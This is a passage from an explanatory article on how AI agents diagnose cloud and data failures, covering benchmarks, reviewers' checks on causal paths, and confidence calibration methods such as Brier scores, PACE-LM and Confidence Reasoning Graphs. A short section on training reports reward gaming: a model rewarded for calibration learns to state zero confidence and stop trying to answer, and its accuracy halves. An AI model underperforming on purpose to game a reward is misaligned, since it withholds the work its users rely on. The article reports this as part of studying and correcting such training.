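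A stronger model made the agent better at naming the cause but barely better at tracing the path from it to the symptom. When Lu and colleagues replaced Qwen 3.5 Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same agent, accuracy in naming the cause rose from 79.2% to 90.0%, while the link score on correctly diagnosed cases rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. These figures give engineers little reason to trust an agent's explanations more when it becomes more accurate at naming causes.

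### What agents get wrong when they investigate

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues ran five models on all 335 cases of the original OpenRCA, 1,675 runs in total. The best model identified the component, time and reason all correctly in only 12.5% of cases. They then used another model to look for 12 types of failure in the runs, and checked its classifications themselves. Seven of the types, listed below, concern the agent's own reasoning and code. A run can have more than one type of failure.

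| Failure | Share of runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Misread data | 71.2% | Gave the figures a meaning they did not have |
| Incomplete exploration | 63.9% | Skipped a relevant component or measurement |
| Symptom taken for cause | 39.9% | Blamed an early anomaly without looking upstream |
| Faulty code | 27.2% | Wrote analysis code that did not run correctly |
| Narrow sources | 26.9% | Used only one kind of data, usually measurements |
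| Wrong time | 23.3% | Looked at the wrong period, mostly through time-zone errors |
| No cross-check | 18.6% | Accepted a finding without testing it against other data |

The first two were common in all five models, and Kim and colleagues attribute them to the program around the models. One model (the controller) plans the investigation, and another (the executor) writes and runs the code. The controller sees only a summary of what the executor found. All five models ran in the same program, so the results can't distinguish a fault in the program from a weakness the models share, but later work supports Kim and colleagues' explanation.

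*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with simpler ones on 90 cases from eight public datasets. With the model GPT-6 Luna, the controller and executor ranked the right component first in 32.2% of cases. The same model did so in 68.9% of cases in Codex, a general coding agent that can query the data freely. The best run, GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex at a high reasoning effort, reached 88.9%. Current agents are much better at finding the faulty component than those in Kim and colleagues' study. But Bi and colleagues scored only the component names, so their figures don't show how often the agents had the path right.

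### Scoring the investigation as well as the answer

Two other benchmarks from 2026 check which evidence the agent looked at. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) injected 754 faults into two demonstration applications and saved the diagnostic tools' output for each one, so that every agent could investigate identical incidents. For each case, they also listed the facts an agent must establish to support the right answer.

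In one case, a currency-conversion service could not send requests to any of its running copies because it required two labels, its own name and "production", and the copies lacked the second. To support this diagnosis, an agent has to see that the service's list of copies is empty, which labels the service requires, and which labels the copies have. It can get the last two facts from separate queries or from one configuration file. An agent that reads only the required labels can guess the rest, often correctly, but its evidence is incomplete.

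GPT-5 named the right component and the right type of fault in 68% of cases on both applications. In nearly half of these right answers, its evidence was incomplete (33.1% of all cases on the first application and 29.4% on the second). On the first application, it named the right component in 86% of cases, so in about 18% it made a mistake much like the checkout agent's, finding the right component but not the type of fault.

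Cloud-OpsBench examined 100 trajectories, from three models, in which the agent reached the right answer without collecting all the evidence. In 73 of them, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it back to its source. In another 22, it guessed from evidence that fitted several faults. Complete evidence doesn't guarantee a right answer, though. In about a fifth of cases, Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, collected everything it needed and still gave the wrong diagnosis.

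*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) does something similar for databases. In its main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue as $124 million instead of $127 million because a table of exchange rates is serving the previous day's rates. Two agents blame the exchange-rate table. One inspected the rates and the payments converted with them, and followed the figures through to the dashboard. The other read only the dashboard figure and a build log. Kwok and colleagues call it a lucky guess when an agent, like the second one here, names the right cause after inspecting less than half of the accepted path.

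Seven models gave the right answer in 48% of runs on average, and 18% of those right answers were lucky guesses. All 75 lucky guesses came from cases with an explicit error, such as a failed build, and none came from the 105 right answers to cases like the exchange rates, where a figure was wrong but nothing had failed. This is probably because an error message often reveals the cause. In a pilot with renamed columns, where the error message included the column's name, GPT-5 was right every time, but 92% of its runs were lucky guesses. A reviewer should probably be more suspicious of an explanation when the error message already contains the answer.

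The evidence score may also be useful in training. Kwok and colleagues rewarded a model for inspecting the relevant evidence when its answer was right. The share of its right answers that had enough evidence rose from 83.7% to 94.6% on held-out cases, and its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%.

### The repeatability gap

An agent may also reach the right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Jha and colleagues, whose graph-based agent appeared in the previous section, measured this for a more ordinary design in which one model alternates between querying the data and reasoning. With the best model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, the agent was right in at least one run for 89% of scenarios, in most runs for 74%, and in every run for 51%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first two figures differed by 32 percentage points.

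A programmer can tolerate such a gap, because they can easily generate several versions of some code and keep one that passes the tests. There are no such tests for an incident diagnosis, and often the only way to confirm it is to carry out the repair, which may do damage if the diagnosis is wrong.

Much of the variation seems to come from the order in which the agent sees the evidence. Jha and colleagues reordered investigations so that the agent followed the path from symptom to cause first, without giving it any new information. The rate of success in most runs rose by 14% to 70%, depending on the model. Without the reordering, agents tended to keep an early wrong belief after seeing contrary evidence.

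Stronger models give more consistent results across runs. Bi and colleagues ran two agents three times on each case. With GPT-6 Luna, the agents got between 32% and 36% of cases right in some runs but not all, compared with 7% to 8% with GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Five checks on a causal path

A reviewer can test the causal path in the checkout agent's report without repeating the whole investigation. A second program can do the same checks.

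The reviewer should check timing first, since a cause has to come before its effect at every link. The release reached the shop's servers one at a time, so if one server was updated at 08:58 and another at 09:06, the timeouts on each should begin after its own update. Timeouts that began before a server's update would be strong evidence against the path. In one of Bi and colleagues' cases, the logs show an inventory service answering requests until 01:59:22 and the shopping cart failing to reach it from 01:59:23, but few incidents are this clear. The reviewer should also check that all the logs use the same time zone, because Kim and colleagues' agents often got this wrong. The false explanation about slow code passes the timing check, because the code and the settings file arrived together.

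A real dependency must also connect the cause to the symptom, so that the effect could travel between them. A trace of one failed checkout should show the shop's payment code calling the provider. The direction of the call matters too, because a failure often spreads from the called service back to its caller. Lu and colleagues found that agents misread such records, often by reversing caller and callee, in 86% of one model's failed runs and 61.5% of another's. In the inventory case, two of the agents wrongly blamed the cart, which had many errors. The inventory service had none because no requests were reaching it. A connection can exist even if the official system map omits it. In Jha and colleagues' flash-sale example, nobody had registered the gateway's calls to the processor, and only the traces showed them.

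Each link then needs its own evidence. About 1,080 of the shop's 12,000 checkouts failed, compared with the 24 expected at the normal rate. If the reviewer matches failed checkouts to payment calls and finds that 1,050 of them had a timeout, the link from timeouts to failures is well supported. If only 400 did, something else is also causing checkouts to fail. The link from the new code to the timeouts is much weaker. The agent knows that the timeouts occur only on the new version, but it has no measurement showing that the code runs slowly. When the reviewer asks for one, it shows that the code takes as long as it did last week and that the calls spend their time waiting for a connection.

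This check may well catch more errors than the timing check. In Lu and colleagues' sample of failed runs, the agent claimed a link without testing it in 54% of one model's failures and 68% of the other's. It neglected timing in only 4% and 9%.

The reviewer can also ask for a prediction about data nobody has looked at yet. If the payment code is slow, a payment should take a long time even when only one customer is checking out. If the connection limit is to blame, payments should be quick until a server has to handle six at once. Logs from the quiet minutes before dawn, on any server that already had the new version, would show which explanation is right without anyone touching the live system. The agent should write down its prediction before reading those logs, because it could make almost any result fit its explanation afterwards.

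Finally, the reviewer can have the agent investigate again from the original alert, without showing it the earlier report, and compare the causal paths as well as the causes it names. The agent might name the deployment as the cause in all three of three runs, but give a path through the connection limit in two and through the slow code in the other. Comparing only the named causes would miss this difference, and the two paths require different repairs.

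Agreement between runs is limited evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time. With GPT-6 Luna, Bi and colleagues' two agents failed on 14% to 16% of cases in all three runs. Repeating the run with a different agent design may help. Lu and colleagues found that the mix of failures was more similar when two models ran in the same design than when the designs differed, so a second model in the same design is more likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

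### Letting a program do the checking

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which one module quickly drafts candidate causes and another verifies them. Lu and colleagues built DiagGuard, an add-on for existing agents. It gives the agent a profile of the available data before its first query, has it check its plan for common omissions, and requires it to reconcile its answer with the evidence before committing to it.

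DiagGuard raised accuracy in all 14 tested combinations of agent, model and benchmark, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The largest gain was for an agent that had been right only 3.5% of the time. In a test on 400 incidents with five runs each, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, and the data profile and the audits contributed about equally. On another benchmark, the share of runs with an untested link fell from 57.3% to 44.7%, which is still high.

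Instructions alone worked less well for Kim and colleagues. They told an agent about the common failures, or made it state a hypothesis for each kind of measurement. The second change made the agent explore more widely, but it still misread what it found, and neither change meaningfully improved its diagnoses. Their test was small, with one model and 70 tasks, but DiagGuard also didn't significantly reduce how often agents misread the meaning of service data. Checklists seem to help an agent collect evidence more than they help it understand that evidence. For now, a person should look at some of the raw data behind each link, not only at the agent's description of it.

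### Limits of the benchmarks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from faults that researchers injected, which is how they know the true cause. These faults may not resemble naturally occurring ones, and Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't match the frequencies of real incidents. Many real faults are also partial or intermittent, such as a network device that drops 2% of its traffic in one direction. Selecting which cases to keep changes the mix further. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) reports 1,430 validated cases from 9,152 injections. The OpenRCA 2.0 snapshot excludes every case whose causal graph contained a loop, but loops do occur in practice, for instance when failed requests trigger retries that overload the system and make more requests fail.

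A label may also leave out a valid path. Kwok and colleagues accept only one path per case, and in 7 of their 64 tasks an agent that followed a different, equally short path could be marked as having guessed the cause by luck. Cloud-OpsBench accepts alternative paths. Its audit found that only 5 of the 100 trajectories with incomplete evidence had used a valid path that the annotators had missed, so most of the gaps it reports are probably real. Both benchmarks can also be too generous, because they record what the agent looked at and give the same credit whether it reasons from the right table or opens it and then ignores it.

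Critics doubt that we can learn much about production systems from the scores. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* argues that such benchmarks largely don't measure causation, scale and system structure, the hardest parts of the job. Traversal has an interest in the matter because it sells software in this field, but independent researchers have found problems too. When Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases from public datasets, only 348 passed. They rejected 56 because they could find no evidence of the fault in the data, which means an agent could only guess the answer. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) point out in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that a method can have the best pooled score over several applications without having the best score on each of them.

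Scores also vary widely between benchmarks. On *RCA Bench*, run by the monitoring software vendor Edge Delta, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.967 out of 1 and Grok 4.5 scores 0.963. On DataTrace, GPT-5.6 Sol finds the right cause in 68.8% of runs and Grok 4.5 in 30.5%. The tasks are different, so both results could be right, but a company that saw only the RCA Bench scores would think the two models interchangeable.

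## Obtaining a confidence figure and measuring its calibration

The checkout agent calculated its 0.76 from guessed priors and likelihoods. Most language-model agents just write a number at the end of the report. A single incident can't show whether either kind of number is well calibrated, because diagnoses stated at 0.76 should turn out wrong about a quarter of the time. To judge an agent's confidence, a company needs a record of many past diagnoses, with the confidence the agent stated for each and whether the diagnosis was right.

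The company also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. The models tested on OpenRCA 2.0 often named a correct service without a verified path from it to the symptom, so a confidence figure that was well calibrated for the service would have been too high for the path. The report should therefore say which claim the figure is for.

### Three measures and a worked example

Here is an invented record of 100 diagnoses.

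| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share that proved right, with each group weighted by its size:

calibration error = Σ (diagnoses in group / all diagnoses) × |share right − stated confidence|

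The expected calibration error for this record is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.13. When an agent states many different confidence figures, the analyst first sorts them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and uses each bin's average.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. At 0.9, each right diagnosis adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The three groups add 12.5, 7.5 and 5, so the score is 25 / 100 = 0.25. Lower is better. An agent can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. If its diagnosis has a probability p of being right and it states q, the expected score is

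p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q equals p.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right diagnosis had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The record has 63 right diagnoses and 37 wrong ones, which makes 2,331 pairs. The right diagnosis has the higher confidence in 950 of them and ties in 841, so the AUROC is (950 + 420.5) / 2,331 = 0.59.

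Now suppose the agent had stated 0.63 every time, or had stated 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for the three groups.

| What the agent states | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.250 | 0.59 |
| 0.63 every time | 0 | 0.233 | 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.227 | 0.59 |

Stating 0.63 every time scores better than the original figures on both calibration error and Brier score, even though it doesn't separate easy cases from hard ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns about this kind of forecaster. It also describes how the Brier score splits into three terms. The first measures miscalibration and raises the score, the second measures how well the forecasts separate easy cases from hard ones and lowers it, and the third depends only on the overall success rate. For the original figures,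 these terms are 0.023, 0.006 and 0.233, which give a Brier score of 0.233 + 0.023 − 0.006 = 0.250. The separation term is small because the agent was right 70% of the time when it was most confident and still 50% of the time when it was least confident.

Calibration estimates from small groups are imprecise. Ten right out of 20 looks like perfect calibration at 0.5, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.30 to 0.70, so the agent's confidence could be off by 20 points in either direction. The interval for the group of 50 runs from 0.56 to 0.81, which excludes the stated confidence of 0.9, so the agent is probably overconfident there.

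Chance also pushes calibration error upward, because the formula counts gaps in both directions as positive. A perfectly calibrated agent that stated 0.5 on 20 cases would show an average gap of 0.09 between its stated confidence and the fraction it got right. Lin and colleagues add that changing the number of bins, or how the analyst draws them, can change which method comes out best. Any published calibration error should include the number of cases in each bin.

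### How well agents judge themselves

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. A second copy of each model then estimated the probability of success. The second copy saw only the task and the existing code in one condition, and the finished patch in another. In a third, it had to look for faults in the patch before giving a number.

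| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the work | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every estimate was far too high. Overconfidence was also more common than underconfidence, with 62% of predictions for failed tasks at 0.7 or more and only 11% of predictions for successful tasks below 0.3.

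Estimates made after the work were slightly worse at separating successes from failures than estimates made before it, even though the judge had more to go on. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but one case suggests how such a drop could happen. Before the work, a judge gave a browser change a 45% chance of success because the programmer would have to know the exact name of a setting without being able to look it up. After reading a tidy patch, the judge raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. A fluent causal explanation could well have the same effect on an agent that rereads its own diagnosis.

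Asking during the work didn't help much either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% when three quarters was done, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. An engineer who saw that drop would learn almost nothing about whether the diagnosis was going wrong.

Instructing the model to look for faults reduced its overconfidence but raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. Whether the instruction adds information depends on the model. For Claude, it lowered estimates by 16 points on failed tasks and 8 on successful ones. A larger drop on failed tasks is the right pattern, though the difference could be chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered both by about the same amount. Kaddour and colleagues could reduce that model's calibration error from 0.30 to 0.01 by applying a statistical correction to the ordinary estimates.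 But the AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected figures must be close to 35% every time.

The judges in this study could read files but not run code, so an agent that can test its own work may do better. But newer models are still badly overconfident when they judge a finished run by reading it. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rate agents' work on office tasks. The agents had completed 39% of the tasks, and the model's ratings had a calibration error of 0.58 and an AUROC of 0.50.

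The tools an agent uses also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three settings: answering from memory, using a tool because the prompt told it to, and using the tool after training. They measured average confidence only on questions the model got wrong in all three settings, so a change in accuracy could not explain a change in confidence. On one set of factual questions, web search raised average confidence from 0.88 to 0.90 when prompted and to 0.95 after training. On a set of mathematics problems, running code lowered it from 0.97 to 0.91 when prompted and to 0.89 after training.

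Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that code often fails visibly, with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, so the model becomes more confident just because it has searched. Fault diagnosis involves both kinds of tool. Reading logs is probably closer to searching, because a query about timeouts will return plenty of timeouts whatever caused them. Replaying a failed payment on a test server is closer to running code. An agent that has only read logs may therefore deserve more suspicion than one that has run a test, although the comparison used one small model and didn't include either kind of diagnosis.

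### Asking, sampling and token probabilities

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the agent for one. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, classifies methods by what they require and concludes that only asking works in a single pass on a commercial model with closed internals. The other methods need token probabilities, repeated runs, or labelled training data.

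A single confidence figure can also combine different kinds of doubt. Matsnev has the agent separately report its confidence in its chosen action and its uncertainty about what the user wants at each step. The agent asks the user for clarification when that uncertainty passes a threshold. The method was tested on household tasks in which half the instructions deliberately lacked a detail. Averaged across five models, it scored 73% higher than a single confidence figure on a combined measure of asking when necessary and not asking otherwise. The checkout agent could also report separately how unsure it is about the cause and how unsure it is whether the user wants the cause or just the fastest repair.

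Some developers have stopped asking the model how confident it is. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Its prototype reported the model's own confidence, but the figure was uncalibrated and changed between runs on the same scenario. The developers replaced it with a label that ordinary code calculates from the share of the agent's tool calls that succeeded and the number of other sources, such as past incidents, that contributed to the prompt. This label is repeatable, but it measures how smoothly the investigation went rather than whether the explanation is correct. The checkout agent's log queries all worked when it blamed slow code, so a rule like this could have given its false explanation a high rating.

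Another approach is to run the agent several times and set the confidence to the share of runs that give the same explanation. If the agent attributes the anomaly to the deployment in seven of ten runs, the confidence is 0.7. Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one, and a mistake that the agent makes on every run will get a confidence of 1.

A variant that needs less compute runs the investigation once and samples several verdicts on it. King and colleagues had a model judge each completed run true or false ten times, and used the share of "true" answers as the confidence figure. On the office tasks this gave a calibration error of 0.45, hardly better than the 0.49 they got by asking the same model for a confidence figure directly. All ten verdicts rest on the same evidence, so a misleading step in the run will probably affect all of them.

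Language models also compute a probability for each token, or fragment of text, that they write. An analyst can use the geometric mean of these probabilities over the agent's final action as its confidence. If the agent's model doesn't expose them, a second model can estimate how likely it would have been to write the same text. King and colleagues tried this with an open model. On programming tasks the calibration error was 0.10, but the AUROC was 0.47. The calibration error was low because the figures clustered around 0.69, close to the 73% success rate, much like those of the agent that always states 0.63. How predictable a diagnosis's wording is has little to do with whether the diagnosis is correct.

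### PACE-LM and the use of past incidents

*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to use records of past incidents to estimate confidence in diagnoses of cloud failures. The diagnoses came from GPT-4 and older models and were right at most 43% of the time, so engineers needed help telling which ones were right. In one example, some virtual machines became unreachable after a reboot. The model blamed outdated firmware, and nothing in the wording of its explanation suggested that it was wrong. The actual cause was an operating-system function that mixed up the numbering of processor groups.

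Their method works in four steps.

1. Search a store of about 98,000 past incidents for those most similar to the new one, usually around 15.
2. Ask GPT-4 several times whether these incidents provide enough evidence to judge the new one, and take the share of "yes" answers.
3. Ask GPT-4 to analyse the proposed cause against the same incidents and score it, again several times, and average the scores.
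4. Convert the two averages into a confidence figure, using a mapping chosen to minimise calibration error on 2,000 other past incidents.

On 3,000 test incidents, the calibration error was 0.05 to 0.08, depending on which model had proposed the causes. Using the score from step 3 alone, without the mapping, gave errors of 0.26 to 0.46. The mapping accounts for much of the improvement but not all, since the error was still 0.16 to 0.22 with a mapping and no step 2. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate right ones when the past incidents provided little evidence, which explains why it helps to ask about the evidence separately.

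These results call for caution for two reasons. First, GPT-4 also produced most of the labels, by comparing each proposed cause with the one engineers had recorded, so the method and its test may share some errors. However, people checked the GPT-4 diagnoses given at least 80% confidence, and rated 86% of them clearly or very similar to the recorded cause. Second, the method depends on incidents recurring. A failure unlike anything in the store should get a low score in step 2, which is sensible, but it leaves the engineer without a useful figure for the incidents that are hardest to diagnose.

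### Training an agent to state its confidence

If developers can change the model itself, they can reward it for good confidence figures. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Ordinary training rewards only right answers, so a model loses nothing by being sure of a wrong one. Adding the Brier score changes that:

reward = (1 if right, else 0) − λ × (stated confidence − outcome)²

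The weight λ sets how much calibration counts. Xuan and colleagues found a flaw in the obvious choice of λ = 1. Any answer stated with zero confidence then earns a reward of 0, whether it is right or wrong, so the model can guarantee that reward by not trying to answer correctly and reporting zero confidence. With Qwen2.5-3B, the calibration error on one set of questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy also fell from 43% to 22%. A company would not want its diagnostic agent to improve its calibration by diagnosing fewer anomalies.

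Their alternative keeps the reward ranges for right and wrong answers from overlapping. With stated confidence q, a right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one earns −β₂q², so a right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the model still does best by stating its true probability of being right. If they differ, the confidence that earns the most reward shifts away from that probability. Trained this way, the same model reached 46% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.30, which is worse than 0.09 but comes with a better balance of accuracy and calibration. On a separate set of factual questions not used in training, the error fell from 0.61 to 0.19, and AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76. On competition mathematics, calibration error stayed above 0.5 even after training.

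These rewards apply to a final answer. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The agent attempts each task six times. Every step is labelled with the outcome of its attempt, success or failure, and the agent's stated confidence at that step earns a reward of 1 − (confidence − outcome)², which is higher the closer the confidence is to the outcome. The outcome is easier to label than whether a step was right, because many different actions can be reasonable at a given step.

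Hathidara tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward, with no loss of task success. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only about 6% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

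The agent did learn something more, as the success rate among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Hathidara compared steps from different tasks, and steps from different attempts at the same task, and found that the improvement was mainly between tasks. The trained agent was better at recognising from the start which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one. In a second simulated environment, it became somewhat better at telling good attempts from bad ones, but only in the first few steps.

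This limit matters for diagnosis. An agent trained this way might learn that it is poor at network faults and state low confidence on all of them. That would help an engineer decide which incidents to hand to a person from the start, but it would not help much in judging whether the particular investigation behind the checkout report went wrong.

When confidence is measured along a trajectory, a high AUROC may partly reflect the length of the run, because long attempts tend to fail. In Hathidara's experiments on recorded runs, the AUROC of the agent's confidence rose to between 0.68 and 0.85 after training. A formula using only the step number and the length of the output reached between 0.79 and 0.86, and it matched or beat the agent in two of the three environments. Lin and colleagues likewise found, in tests of four models, that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline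 using the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

King and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, needs only one trajectory and requires no training or past cases. It starts from the claim that the agent accomplished its task and breaks that claim into parts that a model can judge separately. The idea comes from assurance cases, the structured arguments that safety engineers use to show that a system, such as a railway signal, is safe.

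1. A language model splits the main claim into smaller ones. Each must be necessary, and together they must be enough, so that the main claim is true exactly when all the parts are. The model can also restate a general claim in terms of the specific task. For a bug fix, "the reported bug is gone" might become "the loop now processes every item exactly once".
2. The model goes through the trajectory and attaches evidence to each of the smallest claims, citing the steps it came from. It labels each piece as supporting the claim, undermining it, or leaving it unverified. If the agent tried to run the project's tests and gave up when the installation failed, that is unverified.
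3. In a separate call for each of the smallest claims, a model reads the evidence and a shortened trajectory and gives the probability that the claim is true. The instructions tell it not to treat an unverified claim as false, and mention 50% as the figure for someone with no information either way.
4. An ordinary calculation multiplies these probabilities together.

The label "unverified" exists because agents often do the right thing and then stop without confirming that it worked. A model that gives one overall number can easily overlook a check that was never done, but here the missing check is an item that somebody has to score.

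King and colleagues designed and tested their method as a way to score whether an agent completed a task. Their experiments don't cover causal diagnosis, but applying the method to it is a natural extension because a causal path is already a claim made up of parts. The table applies the method to the correct account of the checkout errors, using invented scores.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Score |
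|---|---|---|
| The release cut the limit on simultaneous payment calls from 50 to 5 | Supports: the settings file. Unverified: nobody has read the limit from a running server | 0.95 |
| The lower limit makes calls wait until they time out | Supports: calls spend their time waiting for a connection. Unverified: nobody has compared quiet periods | 0.90 |
| The timeouts make checkouts fail | Supports: 1,050 of 1,080 failed checkouts had a timeout. Undermines slightly: 30 did not, against 24 failures on a normal day | 0.90 |

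The product is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.77. This is close to the agent's earlier 0.76 only by coincidence. The 0.76 was the probability, before anyone had opened the settings file, that the deployment was to blame by any mechanism. The 0.77 is the probability of the whole causal path, which can't exceed the probability of the cause it starts from, given the same evidence.

Multiplying the scores is correct only if the parts are independent, given the evidence. King and colleagues give limits that hold however the parts depend on each other. The chances of error here are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10. If no two errors ever occur together, the chance that at least one part is wrong is their sum, 0.25, and the path has a probability of 0.75. If the errors overlap as much as possible, that chance falls to 0.10, and the path has a probability of 0.90. The path's probability is therefore between 0.75 and 0.90,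 assuming that the three scores are right.

The range widens quickly as the scores fall. With three links at 0.6, the product is 0.22, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. Lin and colleagues give an extreme example in which two steps depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product is 0.25. But the true figure is 0.5 if both steps need heads, and 0 if one needs heads and the other tails. One remedy, which King and colleagues describe but did not test, is to score each part assuming the earlier ones are true. Those scores can be multiplied even when the parts are not independent. This method also suits a causal path, since it is easy to ask, "If the limit really is 5, how likely is it that the calls are queuing?"

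The method is most useful for catching an ungrounded diagnosis, such as the agent's first report, which blamed slow payment code. Suppose the claim that the release put new payment code on the servers gets 0.95, and the claim that timeouts make checkouts fail gets 0.90. The middle link, that the new code is slow, might get 0.5 because the agent never measured the code's speed. The product of the three is 0.43. Once the reviewer's measurement shows that the code runs as fast as it did last week, that link might drop to 0.05 and the product to 0.04. The low figure is correct for the explanation, even though the deployment is still the right cause.

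#### Results by benchmark

King and colleagues tested the method on about 2,100 runs by three agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported problems in real software), EnterpriseOps-Gym (office work across systems such as email, calendars and personnel records) and SkillsBench (long tasks with written instructions for specialised skills). The table gives calibration error first and AUROC second. The open model Qwen-3.8 27B produced all the figures.

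| Method | SWE-bench Verified (73% success) | EnterpriseOps-Gym (39%) | SkillsBench (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | 0.18, 0.66 | 0.49, 0.60 | 0.41, 0.65 |
| Ten sampled verdicts | 0.24, 0.54 | 0.45, 0.62 | 0.45, 0.60 |
| Token probabilities | 0.10, 0.47 | 0.22, 0.61 | 0.16, 0.46 |
| Confidence Reasoning Graph | 0.09, 0.57 | 0.13, 0.62 | 0.11, 0.65 |

The graphs had the lowest calibration error on all three benchmarks. They were no better at discrimination than just asking, and on SWE-bench Verified they were worse. King and colleagues found the same thing when they tried two other agent programs on those programming tasks. With Claude Code, the graphs cut calibration error from 0.19 to 0.11, but their AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.64 for asking.

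The graphs' Brier scores were 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 on the three benchmarks. Giving each benchmark's average success rate as the confidence for every run would have scored about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25, so the method did about as well as knowing only the agent's average success rate. Asking for a confidence figure scored 0.22, 0.47 and 0.41, which is slightly worse than the graphs on the first benchmark and much worse on the other two. The method is therefore still useful for a new agent whose success rate is unknown, but less useful to a company that already has good records.

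Most of the gain came from scoring the parts and multiplying the scores. On a separate development set, asking the model for one confidence number gave a calibration error of 0.38, even when the prompt suggested reasoning in parts. Building the whole graph, showing it to the model and then asking for one number gave 0.35. Scoring each part and multiplying gave 0.10. How the scores were combined also mattered a lot. On the office tasks in that set, averaging gave an error of 0.51, taking the lowest score gave 0.28, and multiplying gave 0.13. Several strong links can keep an average high when one link is broken, even though a single broken link makes the whole causal path wrong.

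Multiplication has its own bias, because every added part lowers the result. Ten links at 0.95 give 0.60, so an agent that describes a path in fine detail gets a lower figure than one that describes the same path in three steps. When GPT-5.6 Sol built and scored the graphs, average confidence on the office tasks was only 0.15, although 39% of the runs had succeeded. Its figures were less well calibrated than Qwen's, even though separate checks found that it followed the rules for splitting claims better. Some of Qwen's good calibration may therefore be luck, with overconfident scores roughly offsetting the reduction from multiplication. An agent that reports causal paths should probably use a fixed level of detail, such as one link per service or component.

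The graph is also only as reliable as the evidence in it. In one run, the system rejected an agent's attempt to create a support case with a status that was not allowed, and the agent then corrected the status and finished the job. The graph included the rejection but left out the correction, so the claim that the agent had followed policy got 0.10, and the overall figure was 0.08 even though the run had succeeded. A person reading the graph could find the step, see the correction and overrule the figure, which they could not do if they were given only the 0.08.

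A causal version would need at least one part that a task-success version does not, the claim that nothing else is causing a large share of the failures. A path can be correct in every link and still leave out a second cause, as often happened in OpenRCA 2.0. If the checkout agent gave this claim a confidence of 0.9, its overall figure would fall from 0.77 to 0.69. Someone would then have to test the whole scheme on incidents with known causal paths, because a method calibrated on bug fixes may not be calibrated on explanations.

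### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on how much access a company has to the model, how much it can spend on each diagnosis, and how many past cases with known causes it has.

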